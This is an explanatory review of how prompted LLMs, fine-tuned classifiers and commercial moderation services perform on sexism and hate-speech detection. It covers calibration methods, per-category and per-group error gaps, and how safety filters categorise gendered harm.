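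Tasks with more categories need more examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of posts that advertise illegal goods and services, found that performance on binary tasks improved little beyond 16 to 32 examples, while performance on multi-category tasks depended much more on the number of examples. The choice of examples can also affect how well a model performs for different groups. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing examples and found that none was the fairest for every model and dataset.

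Larger and newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt is arranged, but less so. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on rating 200 film reviews from very negative to very positive, with 25 examples in the prompt. Reversing the numbers that stood for the five ratings changed between 8.5 percent (GPT-5.4) and 19.5 percent of a model's answers. Reordering the examples changed between 10 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 33 percent (Llama 4 Maverick) of them.

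Some of this instability is random. At a typical sampling setting, GPT-5.4 changed 5 percent of its answers when the researchers ran the same prompt again, and 10 percent when they reversed the numbers. For four of the ten models, the effect of reversal was too small to distinguish from this randomness.

The largest loss of accuracy in these tests was 26 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the examples came after the review instead of before it. That layout is unusual, and the loss is smaller than the 39 points that the small GPT-3 could lose from reordering alone. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that such large swings have become less common in large models since 2021. Small models, which many developers use because they are cheap, can still give every input the same label.

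### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt. It measures the model's preference on a text with no content and then divides that preference out:

1. Write the prompt as usual, but put "N/A" where the text would go.
2. Record the probability $p_k(\text{N/A})$ that the model gives to each label $k$, scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three such inputs, including an empty one.
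3. For each real text $x$, divide the probability of each label by the recorded one.
4. Choose the label with the highest result:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\text{N/A})}$$

In one of the paper's prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 percent when the review was just "N/A". Suppose a new review gets 58 percent for positive and 42 percent for negative, so that its label is positive before calibration. Calibration divides each probability by the one for "N/A". Positive then scores 0.58/0.618, or 0.94, and negative scores 0.42/0.382, or 1.10, so the label changes to negative. With only two labels, calibration is equivalent to moving the threshold for "positive" from 50 percent to 61.8 percent.

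Calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points, but it assumes that "N/A" fits every category equally well. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case where this assumption fails. When the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" produces two identical strings, which biases the model towards "yes". Calibration then penalises "yes" for every real text.

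The assumption is also doubtful for harmful content, because "N/A" is harmless. A good classifier might give it a 5 percent chance of being harmful. Calibration would then lower the threshold for "harmful" from 50 to 5 percent, which would find more abuse but could also flag many harmless posts.

Contextual calibration has mostly performed poorly in newer tests. On Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across five datasets, two of them of hateful and offensive posts, and made the answers slightly more sensitive to reversed labels. Guo and Yuan tested it on 45 combinations of model and label pair in which the model gave nearly every input the same label, and it corrected this in 16 of them.

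Batch calibration did far better in the same test. It subtracts the average preference over a whole batch of real texts instead of the preference on "N/A". For two labels $w_+$ and $w_-$, Guo and Yuan measure the preference as

$$\text{sep}(x) = \log \frac{P(w_+ \mid x)}{P(w_- \mid x)}$$

which is positive when the model leans towards $w_+$. Subtracting the batch average made the models use both labels about equally often in all 45 cases and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the model's preferences held no usable information about the texts.

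However, these batches contained equal numbers of both labels, unlike real traffic. Suppose a classifier perfectly separates 1,000 posts, giving the 990 harmless ones scores spread evenly around −4 and the 10 sexist ones scores around 4. The average score is −3.92, so subtracting it would move nearly half of the harmless posts above zero, where they would count as sexist. Batch calibration is therefore unsuitable for a rare category unless the developer first builds a more balanced batch or accounts for the expected prevalence.

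### Later corrections for weak categories

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense adapted contextual calibration to label names of several tokens. Their method takes the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities and divides it by the same figure for neutral inputs. Across eight datasets and four models, it raised macro-F1 by 6.9 to 8.8 points over the next best method. The gains were largest where there were many labels with long names. On bank customers' questions, which have 77 categories, the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38 to 60, while ordinary contextual calibration scored almost zero because it overcompensated for the short names. With four or five simple labels, the new method did worse than no correction, and macro-F1 on news topics fell from 84 to 78. The EDOS task, which has four categories, may be closer to that case than to the bank questions.

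Another approach uses labelled examples to identify which categories a prompted model neglects. *Let the Fuzzy Rule Speak* (2024) traces low accuracy in some categories to others that consistently receive too much probability. *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (Lin, Wang and You, 2025) builds on that work by choosing one of 49 ways to adjust each category's probability. Thirty multiply it by a fixed weight, and the rest raise or lower it depending on how high it is. A search program tries combinations of these adjustments and keeps those that reduce both the overall error and the differences in recall between categories. The search took less than two minutes, and the method doesn't change the language model.

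With examples of every category in the prompt, the method raised Llama-2-13B's average accuracy over seven tasks from 62 to 75 percent and roughly halved the average difference in recall between categories. Recall rose sharply for some of the weakest categories, such as "entity" in a task that sorts questions by topic, where it went from 4 to 76 percent in one run.

But a correction that improves the average can worsen results for rare categories. In one of the seven tasks, the model sorts statements about pairs of drugs into four kinds of interaction and "negative", which covers most of the test. In one run, Llama-2-13B identified none of the negative statements. The correction raised recall for that label to 81 percent, but recall for three of the four kinds of interaction fell from 55–89 percent to 6–12 percent. The label the model had missed was the most common one in the test, so the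 categories a prompted model handles worst need not be the rare ones. None of the seven tasks concerns harmful content, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

### Twelve categories of comments on GitHub

*Beyond Binary Moderation*, by Dev, Sultana and Bosu, reports in unusual detail how a prompt affects each category. They assembled 1,440 comments from GitHub: 1,000 neutral ones and 40 from each of eleven sexist or otherwise hostile categories. (Their table lists only 30 comments for sexual harassment, which would make the total 1,430.) They wrote 20 versions of a prompt and compared the results by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

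| Prompt version | Main change | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Brief definitions, no examples | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.270 |
| 05 | Advice on tone and sarcasm, 12 examples | 0.330 | 0.366 | 0.325 |
| 14–16 | New name and rules for "victim blaming" | 0.402 | 0.335 | 0.254 |
| 17 | Clearer definitions of "discredit" and "sexual harassment" | 0.490 | 0.363 | 0.312 |
| 19 | 33 examples, rules for overlapping categories | 0.501 | 0.451 | 0.362 |

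Versions 14 to 16 of the prompt improved GPT-4o's score, but the other two models scored lower with them than with the first prompt. GPT-4o's largest single gain came when the researchers rewrote two definitions.

With the last prompt, GPT-4o labelled 84 percent of the comments correctly, but its results varied widely between categories. It found 37 of the 40 anti-LGBTQ+ comments but only 7 of the 40 that discredit someone's skills or intelligence. It labelled 21 of those 40 neutral, as well as 22 of the 40 comments on physical appearance. Many of the comments it missed were short and sarcastic, and it received them without the surrounding discussion.

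GPT-4o's high recall for anti-LGBTQ+ comments came partly from relying on identity words. It gave the anti-LGBTQ+ label to 15 comments that the annotators had marked as sexual harassment, often because they contained a word such as "gay". Its precision for the category was therefore at most 71 percent (37 out of 52).

The eleven harmful categories were about the same size in the test, so rarity there can't explain the differences in performance between them. Rarity on GitHub doesn't seem to explain them either. GPT-4o did badly on "Discredit", which was among the more common categories in the older dataset that supplied most of the comments. "Victim blaming" got one of the best scores even though it had only one comment in that dataset.

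With the first prompt, all three models had an F1 of zero for "victim blaming". In version 14, Dev and colleagues renamed the category "deflection", and GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.75 while the other two stayed at zero. They later renamed it "dismissing", and all three models began to recognise it. Dev and colleagues credit the plainer names, but they also widened the definition and added examples and rules, so any of these changes could have produced the gain. The new comments may also have been easier, since the researchers found 39 of the 40 through keyword searches. Guo and Yuan's experiment with film reviews is better evidence that a name alone can matter, because it changed only the label words.

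The final scores probably overstate how well the models would classify new comments, because the researchers revised the prompt to correct mistakes on the test comments and then scored it on the same comments. For instance, after GPT-4o missed a comment that used "Karen" as a stereotype, they added a rule about such names and a similar example. They acknowledge a risk of overfitting but describe no separate set of comments for the final test. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the F1 on "dismissing" (0.86 and 0.75) and for the number of comments GPT-4o found (34 and 30).

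GPT-4o looks much better when judged only on whether it can tell harmful comments from neutral ones. It found 77 percent of the harmful comments and wrongly flagged 6 of the 1,000 neutral ones, for a precision of 98 percent. But nearly a third of the test comments were harmful. If 1 percent were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 56 percent.

### Harmful sentences in long inputs

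A moderator might paste a whole discussion into a prompt and ask which parts are harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on this task. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from existing datasets into numbered lists, mostly between 600 and 6,000 tokens long, and asked the models to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. Each setting had 128 random lists.

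The models flagged far too many sentences when given one at a time. Llama-3-8B labeled 71 percent of the sentences in a hate speech dataset hateful, when 38 percent were. In the long lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, but it often flagged the wrong sentences. Checking only the total would miss these errors, because a model that flags 25 sentences in a list with 25 harmful ones may have found only 15 of them.

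Macro-F1 was usually highest when about a quarter of the sentences in the list were harmful, and lower when harmful sentences were sparse. When the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, both precision and recall fell. Lower prevalence alone explains the drop in precision but not the drop in recall, so the longer list must have made the harmful sentences harder to find. This kind of rarity is unrelated to the training data and makes a single threat easier to miss in a long, friendly discussion than on its own.

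Llama-3-8B found harmful sentences most often when they were in the first third of the list and least often when they were in the last third. It also detected explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm.

The lists contained random, unrelated sentences. A real discussion might be easier, because earlier messages help explain later ones, or harder, because the harm may be spread over several messages. The models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may overstate the problem for larger models. Splitting a long discussion into shorter pieces is an easy precaution, but splitting it into single sentences would bring back the false alarms.

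### LLM judges

When a judge's verdicts go into a statistic, differences in accuracy between categories distort comparisons of those categories. The GitHub test had 40 anti-LGBTQ+ comments and 40 discrediting ones. A researcher who counted them using GPT-4o's labels would have found at least 52 anti-LGBTQ+ comments and at least 22 discrediting ones. Only 7 of those 22 were discrediting, and the other 15 were sexually objectifying. Correcting for the judge's errors would require separate error rates for each category, and 40 comments are too few to estimate them well.

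The way a labelling task is set up can affect an LLM judge's labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions the same but varied whether the models judged tweets singly or in batches of six, whether they answered the two questions together or separately, and whether they had to state their confidence. Across the models and task designs, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53 percent.

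Much of this range came from the choice of model. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6 percent of the tweets as hate speech on average, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8 percent. Task design also mattered, but its effect was hard to predict. Judging tweets in batches raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

Hate speech was the less common and less stable of the two labels. A standard 95 percent interval for its share, which allows only for the choice of tweets, would extend 1.7 percentage points either side of the estimate. When Reiter and colleagues also allowed for the model and the task design, the interval extended 17.7 points either side. For offensive language, which the models found in more than three quarters of the tweets, the wider interval extended 12.8 points either side. Task design also affects human annotators, but less. Among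 tasks that didn't ask for confidence, the models' results for hate speech varied 1.9 times as much between designs as people's did in an earlier experiment with the same tweets.

Running the judge several times doesn't reveal this problem. Repeated runs of the same model and design agreed closely, with a typical kappa of 0.91. Agreement was lower between different designs (0.76) and between a model and the majority of human annotators (0.54). The models' stated confidence was little help either, because it predicted whether a model would repeat its label better than it predicted whether people would agree with that label.

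These tests concern tweets and comments. Chatbot answers are usually longer and more polite than tweets, so a judge that recognises insults well could still miss a patronising assumption in a helpful reply. Results by category are hard to find for judges that grade chatbot answers for gender bias or other harm. Researchers who compare how often two chatbots produce each kind of bias should therefore check the judge against human labels for each kind, and repeat the comparison with at least one other reasonable prompt.

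## Uneven performance across targets and speakers

High average recall for a category can hide poor recall for abuse aimed at one group. False alarms can be just as uneven, and may occur mainly on harmless posts by or about one group.

### How a group's name raises the score

Words for some groups appear in training data mostly in abusive text. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, for sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups, such as "gay". Annotators had labelled 85 percent of these sentences as hate speech. Here the scarce examples are harmless texts about the group, so a classifier trained on such data can lower its loss by treating the word itself as a sign of hate. This is called identity-term bias.

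A counterfactual swap test reveals the bias by changing only the word for the group. Suppose that a classifier gives the sentence "My straight neighbour teaches maths" a 20 percent chance of being hateful, which is odds of 0.25. In a dataset that is half hateful, a share of 85 percent means that "gay" is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, times as common in hateful texts as in harmless ones. If "straight" is equally common in both and the classifier weighs each word separately, swapping in "gay" gives

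$$0.25 \times \frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.42, \qquad \frac{1.42}{1+1.42} \approx 0.59$$

so the chance rises from 20 to 59 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the classifier would flag only the sentence about the gay neighbour. A language model reads words in context, so the effect should usually be weaker than this, but the model still needs harmless examples to learn when the word doesn't matter.

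Dixon and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 with 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, in which one identity word could be swapped for another. The same year, Park, Shin and Fung reported that a model trained on sexist tweets classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) found that words for women triggered a similar bias in misogyny classifiers. OpenAI later added synthetic contrast examples to its moderation classifier's training data to weaken such associations.

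### Measuring gaps between groups

The simplest measure compares error rates. If $E_g$ is a classifier's false-positive or false-negative rate on texts about group $g$, the largest gap is

$$\Delta = \max_{g,h} |E_g - E_h|$$

A small performance gap between groups doesn't mean a classifier works well. In tests by Aguirre and colleagues on biographies, tweets and hateful posts, the fairest prompted model treated groups alike mainly because it did badly for all of them. It scored about 25 F1 points below a fine-tuned classifier trained to equalise recall.

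Unlike error rates, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) defined three versions of AUC for studying one group at a time. "Background" texts are those that don't mention the group.

| Metric | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | What a low value means |
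|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The classifier can't separate harmful from harmless texts about the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Background | About the group | Harmless texts about the group score too high, which causes false alarms |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | About the group | Background | Harmful texts about the group score too low, which causes misses |

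The two cross-group versions can detect a bias that subgroup AUC misses. Suppose that two harmless background texts score 0.10 and 0.30, and two harmful ones score 0.50 and 0.65. The classifier adds 0.30 to the score of every text that mentions gay people, so similar texts about them score 0.40 and 0.60 if harmless, and 0.80 and 0.95 if harmful. Subgroup AUC is 1, because both harmful texts about gay people outscore both harmless ones. BNSP AUC is also 1. But BPSN AUC is 0.75, because in one of the four pairs a harmless text about gay people (0.60) outscores a harmful background text (0.50). At a threshold of 0.45, the classifier makes no errors on the background texts and one false alarm on the texts about gay people.

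Dixon and colleagues had earlier proposed pinned AUC, which is calculated on a sample where half the texts are about the group and half are drawn at random from the whole dataset. They later acknowledged its limitations, but it is still used.

### Commercial moderation services

In their 2024 audit of five moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC, where a score of 50 is chance level. The table gives scores for two groups on two datasets. HateXplain contains short, mostly explicit posts, while ToxiGen contains machine-written texts whose hate is mostly implicit.

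| Service | Women, ToxiGen | LGBTQIA+ people, ToxiGen | Women, HateXplain | LGBTQIA+ people, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86 | 69 | 86 | 90 |
| Google | 76 | 57 | 68 | 83 |
| Microsoft | 71 | 49 | 76 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 82 | 86 | 86 | 95 |
| Perspective | 90 | 73 | 89 | 89 |

On ToxiGen, four of the five services did much worse on texts about LGBTQIA+ people than on texts about women. On HateXplain, none did much worse, and three did better. An audit's conclusion about which group gets worse moderation could therefore depend on which dataset it used. The texts about each group also differ in difficulty, and a score for each group can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the target.

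For this reason, the audit also included a swap test, in which the researchers swapped 34 words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant groups in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every sample and for every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, words for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average, but the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for women and Black people raised it slightly, and words for Latinx people usually lowered it. Most of these differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because the other words in hateful sentences already pushed the score close to the maximum.

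The swap test didn't explain every failure. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. It also wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, yet the word "Muslim" had little effect on its scores in the swap test. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused these false alarms.

They also read about 2,000 errors by hand. Harmless mentions of a group apparently caused between 6 percent (Perspective) and 27 percent (Microsoft) of the false alarms. In 8 to 15 percent of the misses, the text referred to its target with an unusual word or a paraphrase. A classifier that relies on familiar group names can therefore flag harmless texts that contain them and miss hateful texts that refer to the group in other words.

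### The same sentence about seven groups

HateCheck, a test suite published in 2021, allows a stricter comparison because it repeats many of its sentences for seven groups, changing only the group named. Its developers found that fine-tuned BERT classifiers made errors about twice as often on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, repeated the comparison with four current LLMs from Chinese developers. They used 325 hateful and 96 harmless templates, each in versions about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group $g$, they calculated the excess error

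$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left( e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{h \neq g} e_{th} \right)$$

where $T$ is the set of templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misclassifies the version of template $t$ about group $g$, and 0 otherwise. If a model misses only the version about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it misses only the version about immigrants, the template subtracts 1/6 from the sum for women.

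| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | No clear excess |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women (about 10 percent), but on average it missed about 1.5 percent of the same statements about the other groups. Overall accuracy did not indicate the size of this gap, since MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy and the smallest gap. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for immigrants. No model had a clearly higher miss rate for any of the other five groups.

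The models also had to explain each verdict. Hy4 missed 30 templates when they targeted women but caught them for another group. In 22 of these, it described the hostility towards women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status in an explanation for another group. For example, it attributed "I really can't stand women like you" to personal dislike but called the version about trans people hate speech. These explanations may not reveal what caused the verdicts, because a model's stated reasons can differ from its internal process.

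Ordinary usage may account for part of the gap. "Woman" is a common way to refer to a person, whereas someone who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention a trait. HateCheck labels a threat to murder "that woman" as hateful, but the sentence alone doesn't show that her sex is the motive. Some of the recorded misses are therefore defensible, but others, such as Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening," are not.

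The models didn't consistently separate personal abuse from hate speech either. All four labelled insults such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, although HateCheck doesn't count abuse of an individual as hateful unless it relates to a protected group. Such insults and threats, together with attacks on unprotected targets, made up 24 of the 26 errors that all four models shared.

### Texts that target more than one trait

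*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models identify the trait a text attacks. It combined 46,781 texts from twelve English datasets and labelled them for nine traits: gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. About 70 percent of the texts were biased, and around 12 percent of those targeted more than one trait.

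The table gives gaps in the false-negative rate, in percentage points. The third column compares the traits with the highest and lowest rates. The last two columns compare texts that target both traits with texts that target only one of them, and give the larger difference. For the prompts with ten examples, the researchers chose the labelled texts most similar to the text being tested.

| Model | Set-up | Across nine traits | Gender and sexual orientation | Gender and race |
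|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt, no examples | 61 | 55 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt, ten examples | 30 | 28 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt, no examples | 43 | 74 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt, ten examples | 27 | 16 | 9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 31 | 71 | 55 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Fine-tuned | 31 | 39 | 56 |

The fine-tuned models performed about as evenly across single traits as Llama-3.1-70B prompted with examples, but they had much larger performance gaps on texts with two targets. This may be partly because such texts are less common in the training data. The prompts included labelled texts similar to the one being classified, which seems to have helped the prompted models.

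Llama-3.1-70B had a lower miss rate but also more false alarms. With ten examples, it called 56 percent of the unbiased texts biased, compared with 20 percent for DeBERTa-v2-XL.

Performance on individual traits doesn't follow how common they are. Among the fine-tuned models, socioeconomic status had the highest F1 scores although it was one of the less common traits, and nationality had the lowest. Physical appearance was the rarest trait and also had low scores. Nationality scores may be low because the category overlaps with race. The benchmark counts an attack on Chinese people as nationality bias but an attack on Asian people as racial bias. The mix of source datasets also differs between traits, and some of those datasets use formulaic sentences that a fine-tuned model can classify without error. The gaps between traits therefore can't show how much the target alone affects performance.

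### Who is speaking

The meaning of a slur can depend on who uses it. A gay man who uses an anti-gay slur for himself and his friends may be reclaiming it, but a moderation service usually receives the text without information about its author. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, reclaimed language accounted for 10 percent of the false alarms they read from OpenAI's service, 6 percent from Amazon's, 4 percent from Microsoft's, and none from Google's or Perspective's. These shares are a poor measure of how often each service mishandles reclaimed slurs, because they also depend on how many other false alarms the service raises and how many reclaimed slurs the datasets contain.

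HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, which can create an apparent gap in error rates between groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of all harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs. On the templates that exist for all seven groups, its false alarm rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The errors on reclaimed slurs still matter to people who use those words, but they aren't evidence that GLM tends to flag any mention of Black people.

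By contrast, MiniMax's errors on counter-speech were spread evenly over the groups. It wrongly flagged 27 of 173 HateCheck texts that quote hate speech to challenge it.

Few tests use texts by authors known to be queer. In one, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Dias Oliva and colleagues scored drag queens' tweets with Perspective and found that it flagged too much speech from LGBTQIA+ communities. There is more research on dialect. The audit attributed up to 7 percent of each service's false alarms to dialect, such as African American English. Aguirre and colleagues found that recall on tweets in that dialect and in standard American English differed by less than 10 points for every prompted model they tested. But the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, so the result doesn't show whether the models would wrongly flag the dialect as abuse.

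A prompt can also give the model an identity. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, collected 5,000 Bangla comments and had 17 LLMs choose among six labels, such as "violence" and "not hateful". Their 21 identity categories include female, Hindu, artist and politician. The main test kept the comment the same and changed the identity of the annotator the model had to play, as in "identity = Female". This measures how much a model's labels depend on its assigned identity, not whether it misses more abuse of women or Hindus.

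When the assigned identity switched between "female" and "not female", Qwen 2.5 (7B) changed fewer than 1 percent of its labels, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite changed more than 26 percent in tests with several prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31 percent when the identity switched between "journalist" and "not journalist". Stable labels weren't necessarily accurate, since Qwen's F1 score with the female identity was only 0.41. Developers who ask a model to label as a woman or a Muslim would need to check both that its labels are stable and that real women or Muslims agree with them.

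### Transgender and non-binary targets

Wang and Song found no clear evidence that any of the four models missed hate against trans people more often than hate against other groups. This is encouraging for explicit hate, which the templates test by naming the target and using the same hostile wording for every group. The templates don't cover hostility specific to trans people, such as deliberately using the wrong pronoun or denying that someone's gender is real.

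In most other results, transgender people are not reported separately. Majumdar and colleagues count them under gender, with women and men, while Hartmann and colleagues include them in LGBTQIA+. A classifier could do well on either broad label and still miss much of the abuse aimed at trans people. The audit did find that the word "trans" contributed to false alarms on counter-speech and reclaimed language.

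HateCheck's seven groups don't include non-binary people. Shan and colleagues include them in a swap test with eleven sets of pronouns, ranging from "he" and "she" to "they", "xe" and "ze". They had 22 models continue the same sentence with each set and used Perspective's toxicity scores to measure how much the continuations varied. If Perspective scores unfamiliar pronouns differently, that could look like a difference in the models' writing. The experiment also measures what models write about non-binary people, not whether classifiers protect them. Researchers could test that by putting the same pronouns into hateful and harmless sentences.

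### Hostility towards men

Few datasets label hostility towards men. EDOS is designed to cover only abuse of women, so a classifier trained on it learns to label posts attacking men as "not sexist". HateCheck's templates have no versions about men. The benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues has one label for all gender bias, so its scores can't show whether models miss contempt for men more often than contempt for women.

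Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Ben-Misandry*, found no Bengali dataset on misandry and created one with 5,000 comments. They had GPT-4.1 write all the comments because they considered real examples too rare and too hard to collect ethically at scale. The dataset has one harmless category and five hostile ones, including threats, stereotypes and mockery of men who show emotion. Averaging the outputs of two fine-tuned models gave 96.6 percent accuracy on held-out comments.

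That figure is weak evidence of performance on real posts, because GPT-4.1 may have used the same stock phrases throughout each category. A simple classifier based on short strings of letters reached 91.8 percent, and the word for "custody" was a strong clue to one category. Nipu and colleagues also say that existing moderation classifiers can't recognise hostility towards men, but they didn't test any.

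Swap tests provide some indirect evidence. In the audit of moderation services, words for women scored slightly higher than their counterparts for the dominant group. The difference mostly affected harmless sentences, so it shows that texts about women trigger more false alarms, not that the services miss hate against men.

Studies of moral judgement have also found that LLMs treat men and women differently. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports a significant gender asymmetry in eight of ten models and links one of its two experiments to a wider pattern of judgements that disadvantage men. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) finds that a model may explain the same misconduct differently depending on whether a man or a woman committed it. These patterns may not carry over to classification, because judging a person's conduct is a different task from labelling a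 hateful sentence. If they did, models might excuse hostility towards men more readily, but the models that Wang and Song tested excused hostility towards women more than hostility towards other groups.

Adding men as a target group in HateCheck would help to explain that result too. If Hy4 also treated "I really can't stand men like you" as personal dislike, the likely cause would be that everyday words for gender sound less like references to a protected group. If it flagged that sentence, the problem would be specific to women.

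Whether a classifier should give both versions the same label depends on its definition of sexism. The main argument for a symmetrical definition is equal treatment. Rules against sex discrimination usually protect men too, and a threat or a degrading generalisation can harm its target whatever their gender. A platform that removes a statement about women but keeps the same statement about men also has to justify the difference to its users.

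One argument for an asymmetrical definition is that sexism against women follows a history of legal and economic exclusion, so the same words can do more harm when they target women. Labelling budgets are also limited, and a team that studies abuse of women has good reason to spend its budget on that. Critics of symmetrical definitions add that a classifier might treat complaints about men's violence as hatred of men. Nipu and colleagues address this objection by excluding criticism of patriarchy, reports of crimes by particular men and feminist advocacy from their definitions. A definition can therefore cover both sexes without treating every negative statement about men as abuse.

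Some benchmarks are asymmetrical in less obvious ways. Majumdar and colleagues count a text as biased if it repeats a historical stereotype and as unbiased if it reverses one. In one of their examples, a Mormon and an atheist discuss their dating lives, and the text counts as unbiased because the atheist has several wives. A model that labels both versions as biased would get a false positive for the reversed one. This may account for some of the many false positives from prompted models in their tests.

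A platform or researcher can use an asymmetrical definition if they state it openly, but it changes how to interpret a swap test. Different labels for the same sentence about women and men are evidence of an error under a symmetrical policy, but may be correct under one that covers only abuse of women. Calling a classifier trained on EDOS a detector of "gender-based hate" would overstate what its training data cover.

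### Scarce data, definitions or safety training?

A model can miss hate against a group because its training data contained few examples of it, because its definition of hate leaves the group out, or because safety training made it more sensitive to hate against other groups. All three can produce the same gap in false-negative rates between groups.

Wang and Song tested the effect of definitions by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. That definition lists sex and gender identity as protected characteristics but doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 statements that it had caught before. Its stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list. The wording of the definition caused this increase, since the model and the sentences were the same.

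The definition reduced the excess much less for women. Hy4's excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. An incomplete definition therefore can't explain most of the gap. A general shortage of data on abuse of women also seems unlikely, because gender is one of the most common targets in the datasets that Majumdar and colleagues combined. But Hy4 and DeepSeek may have been trained on a different mix, and the experiment can't separate the effects of that data from those of later safety training.

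Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the services often missed hate against Latinx and Asian people because training examples were scarce. The lower scores for Latinx words in their swap test fit this explanation, but the researchers can't confirm it because the companies don't publish their training data. The scores could also be lower because a company tuned its classifier to react less to those words.

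In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety filter, had an F1 score for detecting any bias of 90 on HateXplain but only 36 on StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypes. The difference seems to reflect the purpose of its training, since many of the stereotypes are polite sentences, which a safety filter isn't designed to catch. Adding ten labelled examples to the prompt raised its overall F1 but widened the gap in miss rates between traits from 51 to 76 points.

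Researchers could isolate the effect of scarcity by training copies of one model on datasets that differ only in how many texts are about one group, then giving every copy the same swap test. To isolate the effect of safety training, they could run the test on a model before and after that training, with the same prompt and definition. None of the studies described here ran either experiment.

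## What safety filters and platforms report for each category

Outsiders can judge the safety filters and moderation systems in everyday use only from independent tests and from what developers and platforms publish. How much they can learn about sexism from these sources depends on which categories the sources use.

### Where gendered harm fits

None of the main safety filters compared here has a separate category for hatred of women. The Qwen Team puts hate speech, harassment, insults, threats, stereotypes and some misinformation into one category called "unethical acts". *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) lists the categories of two filters that also screen images, Llama Guard 3 Vision and LLaVA Guard. *LionGuard 2* (2025) lists those of several commercial services, including OpenAI's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires EU platforms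 to use a much more specific template for their public reports. The table shows the closest category in each scheme.

| Scheme | Hatred of women | Sexual harassment | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts | Unethical acts | Sexual content or sexual acts |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Hate | Sex-related crimes | Sexual content |
| LLaVA Guard | Hate, humiliation, harassment | Hate, humiliation, harassment | Sexual content |
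| OpenAI Moderation | Hate | Harassment | Sexual |
| EU reporting template | Cyber violence against women | Cyber violence against women | Adult sexual material, under "other violations" |

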